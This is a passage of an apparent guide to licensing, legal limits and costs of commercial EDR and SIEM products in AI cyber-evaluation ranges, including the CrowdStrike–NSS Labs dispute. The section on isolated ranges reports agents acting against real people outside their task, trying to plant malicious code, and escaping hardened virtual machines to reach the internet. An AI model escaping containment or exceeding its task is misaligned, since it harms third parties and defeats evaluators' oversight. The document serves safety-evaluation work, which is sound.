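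The mismatch is still worth looking for because vendors spread their terms over several documents. If the main agreement contains an entire-agreement clause and does not refer to the document with the benchmark clause, the assessor can argue that the benchmark clause never became part of the contract.

Network Associates announced an appeal, and observers expected the ruling to have little effect on the industry, according to CRN's *Judge*. The company had already written a milder notice for its new products, in which it asked testers to contact it first to make sure they had the current version but did not require its consent.

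### CrowdStrike's attempt to stop a published test

NSS Labs was a company that published comparisons of competing security products and also ran private tests that vendors paid for. In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired it to test its Falcon product privately. CrowdStrike considered the results inaccurate, and NSS repeated some of the testing. While the two were discussing a third round, NSS said it would also include Falcon in a public test.

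CrowdStrike refused to take part and told NSS not to use its software. NSS got a copy through Constellation, a software reseller that had a contract with CrowdStrike. SecurityWeek reported that CrowdStrike called this a "sham transaction" and accused NSS of piracy and improper use of login credentials.

CrowdStrike sued NSS on 10 February 2017, four days before the RSA Conference, a large security industry event where NSS planned to present its report. CrowdStrike asked the court to stop NSS from using Falcon in any public test and from publishing anything about CrowdStrike or its technology. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused within days (*CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*). The court considered three claims, and an AI assessor that had accepted CrowdStrike's terms would be in a different position from NSS on each.

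| Claim | Why the court doubted it | Position of an assessor that accepted the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the private test contract | The contract barred NSS from using confidential information in a public test, and the court was not convinced that NSS had done so | Weaker: the benchmark clause covers publication itself, wherever the information came from |
| Interference with Constellation's contract | NSS said it never had to click through the terms, and nothing showed that it knew of them; any breach was also in the past | Irrelevant if the assessor is the customer; weaker if a range builder holds the license and the assessor has read the terms |
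| Misuse of trade secrets | Falcon's detection methods are trade secrets, but the report showed only how well the product performed | Similar for detection rates; weaker for a report that explains how an agent evaded detection |

The court saw some merit in one part of the contract claim, the argument that NSS had failed to return or destroy the Falcon software after the private test. But this part was unrelated to the harm from a bad review, and CrowdStrike could seek damages for it later.

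The rest of the reasoning would be more useful to an assessor, because it did not depend on how NSS had obtained the product. The judge held that the harm to CrowdStrike's reputation was not irreparable, since the company could publicly correct any mistakes in the report. A wrongly granted ban would have hurt NSS more, because security products change so fast that nobody would want the results by the time the court lifted the ban. AI assessors can argue this even more strongly, since both the product and the model may be out of date within months. The judge also found that the public had a strong interest in information about products on the market.

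This was a preliminary ruling on an incomplete record. The court did not say that CrowdStrike's benchmark clause was void, and it remarked that Constellation had breached its contract if CrowdStrike's allegations were true. A reseller or range builder that passes a product to an assessor could therefore be the one sued.

### How the dispute ended

NSS published its report, which gave Falcon and one other product the lowest rating, "Caution", according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Fails in Bid to Stop NSS Labs from Publishing Test Results*. The judge had relied on a public exchange between the two companies to correct any errors. But the lawsuit continued, and Vikram Phatak, the head of NSS, told CyberScoop that because of it the company was "limited in what we can say".

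The companies settled in May 2019 on confidential terms. NSS retracted its Falcon results and apologised. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) quotes an NSS statement that the test was incomplete and that Falcon's prevention capabilities had not been switched on.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this admission. Tyz Law Group, which represented CrowdStrike, says in *Injunction & Public Apology* that the settlement required NSS to acknowledge publicly that its testing was incomplete and inaccurate. But the problem NSS described is specific and plausible, and NSS had already conceded that some results were incomplete. The same law firm reports that less than a year later CrowdStrike went back to court to enforce the settlement and won an injunction and its legal fees. CrowdStrike had failed to get these through its original claims.

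In September 2018, NSS also challenged the restrictions by suing CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body in which vendors outnumber testers. NSS alleged that vendors had agreed to use license terms that prevented comparative testing and to boycott testers who did not follow AMTSO's standard. NSS dropped CrowdStrike from the case when the two settled.

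In August 2019, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint in *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation* but allowed NSS to amend it. NSS had not alleged that ESET's license contained such a restriction, and ESET had voted against the AMTSO standard, which was voluntary and did not deal with license terms. NSS had also failed to show how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market, SearchSecurity reported.

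NSS filed a new version in October, and the defendants again asked the court to dismiss it. NSS withdrew the case on 3 December, the day before its reply was due, according to Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that represented Symantec. In its announcement, NSS Labs (2019) said that AMTSO had become fairer and that vendors had made progress in working with testers. Because NSS withdrew without prejudice, it could have sued again. The court never decided whether vendors could legally agree with each other to ban testing. An assessor who finds similar clauses in several contracts would still need evidence that the vendors had agreed on them.

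### Whether a court should refuse to enforce the clause

US courts can refuse to enforce a contract term that conflicts with public policy. *Clicking Away Your Speech Rights* (2007) applies this idea to clauses that ban publishing benchmark results, which Belmas and Larson call "gagwrap". By then, they write, courts had generally upheld software licenses but had not ruled on whether gagwrap clauses are enforceable.

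The test that Belmas and Larson propose draws on contract law and on court decisions about free speech under the First Amendment. Many agreements to stay silent would remain enforceable under this test, but gagwrap clauses would be suspect on public policy grounds. They would not automatically be void, since a vendor could presumably still try to justify one.

A court would probably enforce an ordinary nondisclosure agreement in which two companies agree to keep an unreleased product secret, because each side knows what it is giving up and the public can't buy the product yet. A benchmark clause in standard terms, by contrast, applies to every customer of a product already on sale and denies other buyers the facts they need to choose between products.

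An AI assessor does not fit clearly into either group. Its results matter to the public, including people who will never buy an EDR, which counts in its favour. But it is a professional organisation with lawyers and could have asked for different terms. If it negotiates a research license and accepts limits on publication, its promise looks much more like an ordinary nondisclosure agreement, and a court would have less reason to release it from that promise.

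Vendors argue that they need some control because bad tests mislead buyers. Network Associates said that reviewers had used old versions of its products, and its president told CRN that the restriction was meant to ensure they tested the latest version. NSS's retraction, if one believes it, is better evidence for this argument, because testing an EDR with prevention switched off reveals little about whether it can prevent attacks. The argument also has some force for AI range tests. In Prinos and Brush's lab, leftover alerts changed Defender's behaviour, so a careless tester could have published figures that depended mainly on the order of the runs.

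These examples justify some conditions on publication, but not a general ban. A vendor that can refuse publication can block an accurate test as easily as a careless one, and has more reason to block an accurate test if the result is bad. IBM's conditions deal with outdated versions and poor configuration without giving IBM a veto. The Delaware judge's remedy was public rebuttal, which works only if the vendor can find out what the tester did. An assessor that keeps its range, prompts and transcripts secret would make rebuttal difficult and weaken its best argument against an injunction.

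### What the US statutes cover

The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 comes closest to a federal ban on benchmark clauses. The Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, makes a term in a form contract void from the start if it restricts an individual customer's reviews, performance assessments or "other similar analysis" of a product, and prohibits offering a contract that contains such a term. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states enforce the Act. A customer could presumably also use it as a defence, since a void term cannot be breached.

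The Act may not protect an assessor, because it protects an "individual" who is party to the contract and defines a form contract as one imposed on an individual without a meaningful chance to negotiate. The law firm ZwillGen concludes in *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms* that contracts between businesses are therefore probably not covered. The cases the FTC describes involve ordinary consumer trades such as heating and flooring. The Act gives a reasonable argument to a researcher who tests the free Defender application on a personal computer, but a poor one to an institute that orders 200 Falcon licenses.

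In 2017 the Delaware court cited the Act only as evidence of the public's interest in performance tests, and did not hold that it voided any of CrowdStrike's terms. The court wrote that the Act protects "a party" to a form contract, but the Act protects only individuals. The relevant part of the Act also did not apply until 14 March 2017, about a month after the ruling.

Even when the publisher is an individual, the Act lets a contract forbid the disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial information, as well as content that contains viruses or other potentially damaging code. A detection rate should fall outside both exceptions, but an appendix with the malicious programs that an agent wrote would fall under the exception for damaging code. The Act deals with communication, so it would not obviously remove an internal-use limit, which was the main obstacle to a range test under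 CrowdStrike's terms.

Some state law might go further. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) is a model law on software contracts that only Maryland and Virginia had adopted by 2003. A 2002 amendment to the model text makes a term unenforceable if it stops an end user from lawfully discussing generally available software in public. The amendment does not limit this protection to individuals. But Raysman, Brown and Crowell noted doubts about whether a professional reviewer counts as an end user and whether software with separately negotiated licenses counts as generally available. An assessor would also have to check whether either state had added the amendment to its own law.

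### The right to study a program in Europe and the UK

European law protects testing rather than publication of the results. Article 5 of the EU's software directive, *Exceptions to the restricted acts*, lets anyone with a right to use a copy of a program "observe, study or test the functioning of the program" without the owner's permission, to find out the ideas and principles behind it. They must do this while performing acts that the license already allows, such as loading and running the program. Article 8 of the same directive, *Directive 2009/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), makes contract terms that contradict this right void.

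The UK has the same rules in its own legislation, so a British institute can still use them after Brexit. Section 50BA of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 contains the right to observe, study and test, and section 296A voids terms that take it away.

In *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012), the European Court of Justice confirmed that a licensee may study and test a program without the copyright owner's permission. World Programming had studied a licensed copy of SAS Institute's statistical software in order to build a competing product. When the case returned to England, the High Court held in 2013 that a license for non-production use only could not take this right away. That helps an assessor who faces an internal-use limit, because it suggests that a vendor cannot defeat the right simply by listing permitted purposes.

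It is less clear that a range test counts as study in this sense. The law protects testing that aims to discover the ideas and principles behind a program. An assessor who examines which behaviour triggers an alert, and why, is arguably doing that, but one who only counts how often an agent takes over the network is using the EDR as an obstacle to learn about the AI model. A test plan would be easier to defend if it included questions about how the product works.

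The right to test under Article 5 probably covers an EDR product's sensor but not the cloud service behind it, even though customers buy the two as one product. Article 5 refers to a person with a right to use "a copy" of a program. The sensor on each machine is a copy, and so is a SIEM that the customer installs on its own server. The console and much of the detection logic run on the vendor's computers, and the customer never receives a copy of them. Recital 14, part of the directive's introduction, refers to a right to use "a computer program" without mentioning a copy, so an assessor could argue that a subscription is enough. The vendor has the better argument, because the operative article is narrower and a recital normally cannot widen it.

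The right to study also does not include a right to publish, since the directive lists observing, studying and testing but not disclosure. Article 8 otherwise leaves trade secret law and contract law intact. A European court could therefore strike down a ban on testing and still enforce a ban on publishing in the same clause. The argument that research loses most of its value if nobody may read it supports changing the law, but it is not based on the directive's text.

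SentinelOne's ban on efficacy tests is probably more vulnerable in Europe than its ban on disclosure, while the US consumer statute is aimed more at bans on disclosure. An assessor that operates in both places cannot assume that both protections apply, because a contract usually names the law that governs it. If that is the law of a US state, the assessor would first have to persuade a court that the European rule applies at all.

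### Public bodies have to follow the contract too

Experience in the United States suggests that a government institute's public purpose does not give it more freedom to publish test results. The Department of Homeland Security funded the Software Assurance Marketplace (SWAMP), where programmers could run tools that search code for security flaws. Because no single tool finds every kind of flaw, SWAMP aimed to show users what each tool covered, so that they could choose a combination with fewer gaps.

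In *Vendor Truth Serum*, Klass and Burger, a lawyer and a computer scientist at Georgetown University, looked for a way for public or private organisations to share test results. They examined the contracts, contract law, case law and federal purchasing rules, and found that benchmark clauses prevented this. They concluded that "a contract is a contract, even if it is a bad contract".

They proposed a law like the Consumer Review Fairness Act for organisations, which implies that they did not think the existing Act covered organisations. They also proposed changing federal purchasing rules to prohibit the clause in government contracts. This second change could work without a new law, because a government that buys thousands of licenses can insist on terms that a small research institute cannot get.

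Miller and Heymann, who work at the University of Wisconsin, describe a dispute over a paper that Miller and a colleague published in 2009. The paper compared two commercial code analysis tools, Fortify and Coverity, with a manual review by a security analyst. The tools found only a small percentage of the serious vulnerabilities that the analyst had found, and reported thousands of weaknesses that had no security implications. The licenses at the time allowed publication, but both vendors later prohibited it. Years afterwards, lawyers for one of the companies demanded that the university withdraw the paper. The university's lawyers resisted and won.

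Miller and Heymann report a successful refusal rather than a court decision, so the episode set no precedent. It does show why an assessor should keep a dated copy of the terms. The university had a good answer because the license permitted publication when the researchers did their work. It also had lawyers willing to defend a paper several years old, which a small private assessor might not have.

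### Losing access without losing in court

A vendor can penalize an assessor for publishing even without winning a lawsuit. CrowdStrike can suspend a customer's access without going to court, and it can refuse to renew a subscription. None of the legal arguments above would clearly force a vendor to keep selling to an assessor, because the Consumer Review Fairness Act voids a contract term and the European right belongs to someone who already has a right to use the program.

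Vendors have used this power, or threatened to. In its antitrust complaint, NSS cited a 2018 email in which a Symantec employee wrote that the company would not deal with testers who ignored the AMTSO standard. Raysman, Brown and Crowell mention reports that magazines had to leave products out of comparisons because manufacturers would not supply copies.

The timing of a refusal matters a great deal to an AI assessor. A magazine that loses access to one firewall can still publish its next comparison with the others. An assessor wants to test each new model on the same range as the last one. If it has to replace the EDR, it can no longer tell whether a higher success rate comes from a better model or a weaker product. Finishing all its runs before publishing would protect the current report but not the comparison with the next model.

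A vendor might hesitate to sue a government institute over an accurate report, but it can still decline to renew the institute's subscription. A lawsuit would draw attention to the result and oblige the vendor to prove its losses, while refusing renewal is easy, attracts little attention and needs no explanation. Even if the report leaves out the product's name, the vendor can recognise its own customer, and telemetry from the runs may give it a fairly complete record of the test.

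## Choosing a way to obtain the product

An assessor can obtain a commercial detection product in at least seven ways. The choice determines how long the assessor can use the product, who may log in, and whether it can run in a range without an internet connection. It affects publication less, because trials, government purchases and ordinary subscriptions usually include the same benchmark clause. An assessor that wants to name the product in a report will therefore probably need to negotiate a research license.

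In the table, the entries for subscriptions, trials and government purchases follow the terms of CrowdStrike and SentinelOne. Other vendors may differ.

| Route | What it permits | How long it lasts | Who may log in | Use without an internet link | Publishing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subscription | The customer's own security (CrowdStrike) or internal business, security and operations (SentinelOne) | The term in the order | Employees, and contractors who meet the vendor's conditions | Doubtful, because the vendor hosts the console | Forbidden |
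| Time-limited trial | A limited internal evaluation | As agreed (CrowdStrike) or up to 30 days (SentinelOne) | Employees only (CrowdStrike) | Doubtful | Forbidden |
| Free or self-hosted edition | Whatever its license allows | Often no end date for basic features | People the assessor chooses, within the license | Probably possible after installation | Depends on the license |
| Cloud service billed by the hour | Whatever the provider's terms allow | As long as the account stays open | Account users | No | Depends on the provider's terms |
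| Government framework | Much the same as a subscription | The term in the order | Much the same as a subscription | Doubtful | Forbidden without a negotiated exception |
| Range contractor | Only what the license holder may do | Until the license or the range contract ends | Contractor's staff, if the vendor's terms allow it | Depends on the product | The license holder's limits apply |
| Research license | The test that the parties describe | As agreed | The people or organisations it names | If the vendor agrees to support it | Allowed on agreed conditions |

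### Subscriptions, trials and hourly billing

An ordinary subscription suits a long study because the assessor can test several models against the same product. But CrowdStrike does not let customers cancel an order and generally does not refund fees, so an assessor that learns after buying that the terms forbid its intended use has probably lost the money. CrowdStrike also ties each user account to one person, so the range staff cannot share a login.

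Even a long subscription does not keep the product constant. SentinelOne's agreement for US public bodies requires customers to accept the updates that the platform needs to work properly. It also lets the company use threat data and detections from a customer's systems for its own research and development. If an agent invents a new technique during one test, the product may recognise it a few months later, and the next model tested would face a harder range.

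SentinelOne offers trials to customers who are considering a purchase. It may switch off a trial subscription without notice after 30 days, unless it has agreed in writing to a longer period. The customer must then uninstall the software and confirm this to the company. Both sides must also discuss the results in good faith, so the assessor should not expect to withhold a bad result from the vendor.

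A 30-day trial is short for this kind of test. GPT-6 Astra's median run in Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. Twelve consecutive runs of that length would take about 21 days, leaving nine days for installation, failed runs and any second model. Running copies of the range in parallel would save time but require more endpoints, and the vendor has to approve the number. A trial is more useful for practical checks, such as whether the sensor installs on the range's virtual machines, which internet addresses it contacts, and how to export its alerts.

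Endpoint protection that a cloud provider bills by the hour can suit an assessor that tests in short bursts. The assessor can start the protection with the range and stop paying for it after deleting the machines. All of the provider's license terms still apply. Deleting the machines may not reset the product, because some of the data it keeps on earlier attacks is stored in the provider's cloud, as Prinos and Brush found with Defender.

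### Hosting Elastic Defend

Elastic Defend, the free EDR product in Palk's practice lab, runs on the customer's own servers. Palk used two Linux machines with 60 GB of disk space each. The one with 8 GB of memory stores and displays the data, and the one with 2 GB manages the sensors.

Elastic's free version detects and blocks malware and collects events. Customers can activate a 30-day trial that adds memory analysis, detection of malicious behaviour and attack surface reduction (rules that block risky actions). They can request another 30 days through a page Elastic provides, but Palk did not know how often the company would agree.

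The trial features may matter more than the free ones when the attacker is an AI. An agent that steals a password and then uses ordinary Windows administration tools may never put a malicious file on a machine, so malware detection would have little to detect. An assessor that uses Elastic Defend should report which features it had switched on. The assessor should also finish building the range before starting the trial, since building it can take months.

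As with CrowdStrike's self-hosted log product, the attack records can stay with the assessor. Palk's installation downloads packages from Elastic, so for an isolated range the assessor would need to keep a local copy or install everything before cutting the connection. Palk also warns against using the instructions for a production system, because they leave out many details it would need. An AI range may need some of those details too. In this set-up the two management servers share a network with the other lab machines, where a capable agent could find and attack them.

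An agent that beats Elastic Defend may not beat Falcon or Microsoft Defender. Still, a self-hosted product is not necessarily a weak stand-in. Prinos and Brush cite a 2024 study by Virkud and colleagues, which found that detection rule sets from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic covered only about 48% to 55% of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Products that covered the same technique also did not necessarily catch the same real attacks.

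### Whether government terms remove the benchmark clause

A government institute gets almost no better terms on testing and publication than a private customer. CrowdStrike's terms for US federal buyers repeat the benchmark clause from its standard terms word for word. SentinelOne's government agreement keeps the bans on efficacy tests and on disclosing performance information. Its addendum for public bodies changes many other terms, but not these two.

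| Term | CrowdStrike's US federal version compared with its standard terms | SentinelOne's US government version compared with its standard terms |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark clause | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Permitted purpose | Narrower, because it drops the customer's affiliates | Unchanged |
| Freedom of information | An explicit exception to confidentiality | SentinelOne acknowledges that agencies may have to release information |
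| Changes to the contract | Both sides must consent in writing | Both sides must sign; the standard version lets SentinelOne make changes alone |
| Disputes | Federal procedure; CrowdStrike must keep performing meanwhile | Federal procedure; SentinelOne must keep performing meanwhile |

The federal version of CrowdStrike's terms is stricter about who may benefit from the use of Falcon. The standard terms let a customer use it for the benefit of affiliates, meaning organisations that the customer controls, that control the customer, or that share its parent. The federal version allows use only for the customer's own benefit. An agency that tests a model to advise other departments would have trouble staying within that limit.

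CrowdStrike's freedom-of-information exception, like the legal-disclosure exception in its standard terms, does not apply to the benchmark clause. A contract is very unlikely to override the federal Freedom of Information Act, so an agency might still have to release a detection rate that it had promised not to publish. An institute cannot plan a publication around such a release, because somebody would first have to request the record, and CrowdStrike would normally get notice and a chance to comment.

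The rules on disputes are more valuable because they could protect a study from interruption. If the agency and the vendor disagree about whether a test was allowed, the vendor has to continue its service until they resolve the dispute. But CrowdStrike's federal terms also let it suspend a customer for breaking the restrictions, and they do not specify which rule takes precedence.

SentinelOne's government version also prohibits either side from using the other's trade names without written consent, except that SentinelOne may name its customers in marketing. An institute that negotiated only the benchmark clause might therefore still need permission to print the product's name. The addendum also lets a reseller sue the customer on SentinelOne's behalf.

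The terms CrowdStrike filed for G-Cloud 14, a British government purchasing framework, appear to be its ordinary commercial terms. They include the benchmark clause, and a customer can accept them with a click. A British institute should check whether the framework's own contract takes precedence over the supplier's terms and whether it contains anything that conflicts with the clause.

A government purchase gives the institute a good opportunity to negotiate. CrowdStrike's federal form has a signature block for both parties, so someone with authority at the vendor may have to look at the agreement anyway. The institute can ask for its exceptions then, before it pays.

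### Using a range contractor

A range contractor can build the network, run it and install the security products. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises fully managed ranges with many copies running at once. The company has dozens of ready-made scenarios and builds custom ones around particular attack paths or technologies. AISI credits SpecterOps with designing and building the ranges used in the institute's research on multi-step attacks. SpecterOps' page does not specify who licenses any security products in its ranges.

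The assessor should normally hold the license itself. If SpecterOps bought CrowdStrike Falcon and put it in a range for AISI, SpecterOps would be using the product for AISI's benefit, which CrowdStrike's internal-use limit excludes. CrowdStrike also forbids customers to give third parties access, except for contractors who work for the customer. That exception would not cover AISI, which would be SpecterOps's client. SentinelOne creates the same problem by prohibiting customers from offering any part of its platform as a service to third parties.

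If the assessor holds the license, the contractor still has to meet CrowdStrike's conditions. Contractors are not allowed to see the product's intelligence reports, and any breach by the contractor counts as a breach by the assessor. SpecterOps sells offensive security services, so CrowdStrike could plausibly exclude it as a competitor. An assessor should get a written answer from CrowdStrike on whether this exclusion applies before giving SpecterOps a login.

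SentinelOne's government terms are less restrictive for contractors. An outside company may install and operate the product for the customer if it agrees to the terms and works only for the customer's purposes. The clause does not exclude competitors. But the contractor may not use the product for any third party's benefit, which could be a problem if its staff also prepared reports for the AI developer.

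A builder that sells the same ready-made range to several assessors cannot include one customer's licensed sensor in it. Each assessor would have to install its own copy, and their results would be comparable only if they used the same product version and settings. An assessor that rents a range already containing a commercial product should ask to see the license that covers the arrangement.

### The Horizon3.ai study

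Prinos and Brush published detailed results about a named commercial product in June 2026. They used eight machines, seven running Windows and one running Linux, in three domains across two Active Directory forests. The AI models under test chose which of Defender's protective policies to switch on. Each attack by NodeZero, Horizon3.ai's penetration testing tool, took roughly one to two hours.

The researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Foundation-Sec-8B, a small security model from Cisco, in four paired experiments. Each pair shared one initial attack on the undefended configuration. Each model then changed the policies, and NodeZero attacked again after every change. The 20 attacks, four shared and 16 later, took place over nine days and produced about 2,388 records of attacker activity and 207,000 Defender alerts.

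Prinos and Brush chose Defender because it had the largest market share among commercial EDR products and because its query system, Advanced Hunting, kept individual events in enough detail to match them with the attacker's actions. An AI assessor needs the same kind of matching to tell when the product detected an agent.

The query system was less exact than the researchers needed. For one group of rules, Microsoft reports a given process at most once an hour, with the time of the first event. While NodeZero made 370 attempts to extract credentials, a rule against credential theft fired 55 times, mostly on ordinary Windows activity. Neither of the two rules that the models usually deployed logged a block within a minute of a matching attack. Because of the hourly limit, the researchers could not treat the missing records as proof that the rules had failed.

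Defender's automatic responses also varied without any change by the researchers. On 18 May, an attack on the lab with no added policies produced 111 events in which Defender restricted a user account. Two days later, the same configuration produced 991. Defender also began to block kinds of activity absent from the earlier records. Of the attacker's accounts, it restricted essentially only the one through which NodeZero first got in. An AI agent that started from a different account might have had a very different result.

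The researchers began their clean-ups after the second pair of experiments. The starting number of automatic responses then fell sharply, though the researchers accepted that some variation would remain. This is a reason for an assessor to buy enough time to repeat the undefended baseline throughout the study, since a single baseline from the start may no longer apply a few days later.

The paper says that Defender XDR requires Microsoft 365 E5, an enterprise subscription, and that the high cost of commercial tools keeps them out of much research. It does not say which contract the researchers accepted, whether they asked Microsoft for permission, or whether Microsoft gave it. The acknowledgments do not mention Microsoft.

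This silence could mean that Horizon3.ai had a contract without a benchmark clause, obtained approval and didn't mention it, or never considered the question. The study shows that such a test is technically possible with a commercial product, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft allows one. Another assessor would have to check its own agreement.

### Why vendors check who is buying

Criminals have the same practical reason to want a license as AI assessors do. With a private copy of the product, a criminal can change an attack until the product no longer detects it, without alerting a victim. A vendor that sells to anyone may be helping attackers practise, so it has good reason to check a buyer's identity and purpose.

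An AI range can look suspicious to a vendor that knows nothing about it. The vendor sees a new customer order some endpoints that don't seem to do normal office work, then attack them for days with changing methods. CrowdStrike's federal terms allow immediate suspension if the company believes there is a significant threat to the security of its services, even when the customer has not broken a restriction. The company could mistake a legitimate test for such a threat.

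An assessor can reduce this risk by identifying itself to the vendor before buying. Useful details include its legal name, an official email address, a contact who can answer questions during the runs, the range's machine names and the test dates. A government institute can offer confirmation from its department, and a private assessor could ask its client for a letter. This may slow the purchase, but a vendor that learns the purpose only from telemetry may well stop the test before asking questions.

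Buying through a reseller without disclosing the purpose is a poor alternative, since the vendor's terms would still apply. If the report later names the product, the assessor would also have to explain the concealment.

### Isolated ranges and products that need the cloud

Until the summer of 2026, AISI normally gave agents internet access in its cyber tests, because a real attacker would have it. In August, AISI reported that agents had used this access to act against real people outside their task. Among other things, they had tried to get malicious code into a software project. AISI found no evidence of harm but paused its highest-risk cyber tests.

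By 1 October, AISI was ready to resume most of its testing. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of runs, and a reassessment of how the institute designs its tests. The Zero Energy runs took place in November without internet access.

Isolation is becoming normal elsewhere too. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes offline environments for training and testing its strongest models. AI agents that the company used to attack these environments found new paths to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, from November, recommends limiting agents' permissions and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

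A cloud-managed sensor needs an outbound connection, and an agent that takes over the machine might be able to use it. The assessor could block everything except the vendor's own servers, but OpenAI's findings suggest that a strong agent may get around such a restriction. The vendor also has reason to worry because the connection leads to a service that protects its other customers.

Isolating a sensor raises contract questions as well as technical ones. CrowdStrike licenses Falcon for use in line with its documentation, and SentinelOne expects customers to install necessary updates. A sensor that is offline for weeks may fall outside those conditions, even if it keeps running. SentinelOne's warranty also covers only the current release and the one before it. An assessor should get written answers from the vendor about whether offline use is allowed, which detections stop working, and how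 long the sensor can go without contacting the vendor.

As a compromise, a research license could let an AI range connect only to the vendor's management server. SentinelOne's terms set a similar limit for trials in which the company supplies malware samples. The customer may install the samples only in a separate network that can reach only SentinelOne's management server, unless the two agree otherwise. SentinelOne may also provide its own isolated test environment, but running an unreleased model's agent there would show the vendor a great deal about the model.

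Prinos and Brush switched off Defender's cloud-delivered protection and its automatic upload of suspicious files, because Microsoft can change its cloud-side detection at any time and so alter the experiment. This made the runs easier to compare but removed a protection that many customers use. They still collected alerts through Microsoft's online query system, so the attack records still reached Microsoft.

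### A decision procedure

1. Write down what the test should measure, what the report will say about the product, and who will see its alerts. If the vendor's standard terms forbid any of this, ask for a research license or a signed exception before ordering.
2. Decide whether the product has to be a particular commercial one. If the question is only whether an agent can get past some kind of behavioural detection, try a self-hosted product first and check its license.
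3. Decide whether the range may have any outside connection. If not, choose a self-hosted product or get the vendor's written agreement to offline use.
4. Add up the time for installation, baselines, runs, repeats and the next model. Use a trial only for technical checks that its terms allow, and start it when the range is ready.
5. Make the assessor the license holder. List every contractor and AI developer who needs access, and get the vendor's written approval for anyone who might count as a competitor or a third party.
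6. If a government framework is available, compare its prices and dispute rules with a direct purchase. Add the testing and publication exceptions to the signed order, because the framework probably won't supply them.
7. Run a short pilot with the vendor's knowledge. Check that the product records the attack, that the clean-up works, and that the vendor does not mistake the activity for a crime.

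Some warning signs suggest that the assessor has chosen the wrong route:

- The trial will expire before the last model has finished. An extension request in the final week leaves the vendor in control of whether the study can be completed.
- The vendor suspends the account after the first serious attack, because nobody told it about the test.
- The contractor holds the license, and the assessor cannot get a copy of the terms or renew the subscription itself.
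- The sensor still appears to run, but it has lost its cloud connection and no longer sends alerts.
- Staff describe the purchase to the vendor as ordinary office protection because they expect the real purpose to cause a refusal.
- The draft report calls the product "a leading EDR" only because the contract forbids naming it, so readers cannot tell which defence the agent overcame.

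## Estimating the cost when price depends on data volume

Vendors of log-analysis products set most of their prices for companies whose computers send a fairly steady amount of data every day. An AI range may send nothing for weeks and then run dozens of copies at once for two or three days. The same test can cost a few hundred dollars or several hundred thousand, depending on the vendor's pricing unit.

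### The units vendors charge for

With ingestion-based pricing, the customer pays for each gigabyte (GB) that enters the product. Microsoft Sentinel and Elastic's cloud service are priced this way. The bill depends on the total volume, so a short burst costs about as much as the same data spread over several months.

Google Cloud's *Understand your billing* explains that customers of Google Security Operations (SecOps), Google's SIEM, pay in advance for a quantity of data and receive it as a credit balance. Incoming data reduces the balance, regardless of the day it arrives.

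A daily-capacity license sets a maximum number of gigabytes per day, usually for a year. The customer has to buy enough for the busiest day, even if they don't use the product for the rest of the year. Splunk has traditionally sold its software this way, and it is easy to mistake the annual price for a daily charge. On Splunk's community forum, mustafag1 did this and calculated a cost of $2,268,000 for 100 GB a day. Another user replied that the price covered the whole year and came to about $69,000. Those prices are now out of date.

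Splunk also offers "workload" pricing, under which the customer pays for processing power. Splunk's *Simple and predictable pricing for security professionals* presents this model as a way to remove data limits, but Splunk notes elsewhere that service limits may still apply. Splunk's online estimator converts a daily data volume and a type of workload into a number of computing units, so a range with a very busy day may still need a large purchase. Splunk also offers entity pricing, which depends on the number of assets in the customer's network.

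EDR vendors usually charge by device. It is hard to determine what counts as a device in a range, because the assessor deletes and rebuilds the machines after every run.

### Current prices and free allowances

Sentinel's standard price is $4.30 per GB in the East US region, and prices in other regions differ. UnderDefense, a company that sells security monitoring, took the East US price from Microsoft's price list on 20 October 2026. Customers who commit to a daily volume pay less per gigabyte, starting at $296 a day for 100 GB. Microsoft waives the charge for up to 10 GB a day during the first 31 days of each new workspace (a separate store of logs), for up to 20 workspaces per customer account.

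Elastic is much cheaper, although the advertised price of its fuller security package, "as low as $0.11" per GB, applies only to large customers. In Elastic's pricing example, the first 50 GB in a month cost $0.60 per GB and the next 50 GB cost $0.33 per GB. Since 23 March 2026 the package price has also included endpoint protection for any number of machines, so one bill can cover both the SIEM and the EDR.

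CrowdStrike, Google and Splunk do not publish usable prices for their SIEMs. CrowdStrike licenses Falcon Next-Gen SIEM by data volume and length of retention, and G2's *Falcon Next-Gen SIEM Pricing Overview* notes that the company has provided no price. Google Cloud's *Google Security Operations* tells customers to contact sales, and Splunk sells its security product by quote. *Splunk Cloud pricing verification*, from the price-comparison site CostBench, lists $8,100 a year for 5 GB a day and $24,000 for 20 GB a day as of July 2026, but these figures do not bind Splunk.

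| SIEM | Pricing unit | Public price | Free allowance | Retention included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Sentinel | GB ingested | $4.30 per GB, or from $296 a day for 100 GB | 10 GB a day per new workspace for 31 days | 90 days |
| Elastic Security Serverless (Complete) | GB ingested and GB retained | $0.60 per GB at first, falling to $0.11 | Endpoint protection; 50 GB of outgoing data | None; from $0.019 per GB per month |
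| CrowdStrike Falcon Next-Gen SIEM | Data volume and length of retention | None | 10 GB a day of other vendors' data, for EDR customers | 7 days |
| Google SecOps | Prepaid GB | None | Some logs and alerts, for larger contracts | 12 months |
| Splunk | Activity, computing capacity or data volume | None from Splunk | 500 MB a day, without alerting | Depends on the order |

Some of the free allowances would not help much in a test. Splunk's free tier lacks alerting and other SIEM features, according to CostBench's *All Splunk Plans & Pricing*, so it could store a range's logs but not detect an attack in them. Google's allowance covers alerts from approved EDR products but not their raw logs. It is only available to customers who have one of the two higher packages and meet a minimum annual contract value, which Google Cloud does not state.

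### Two volumes to estimate

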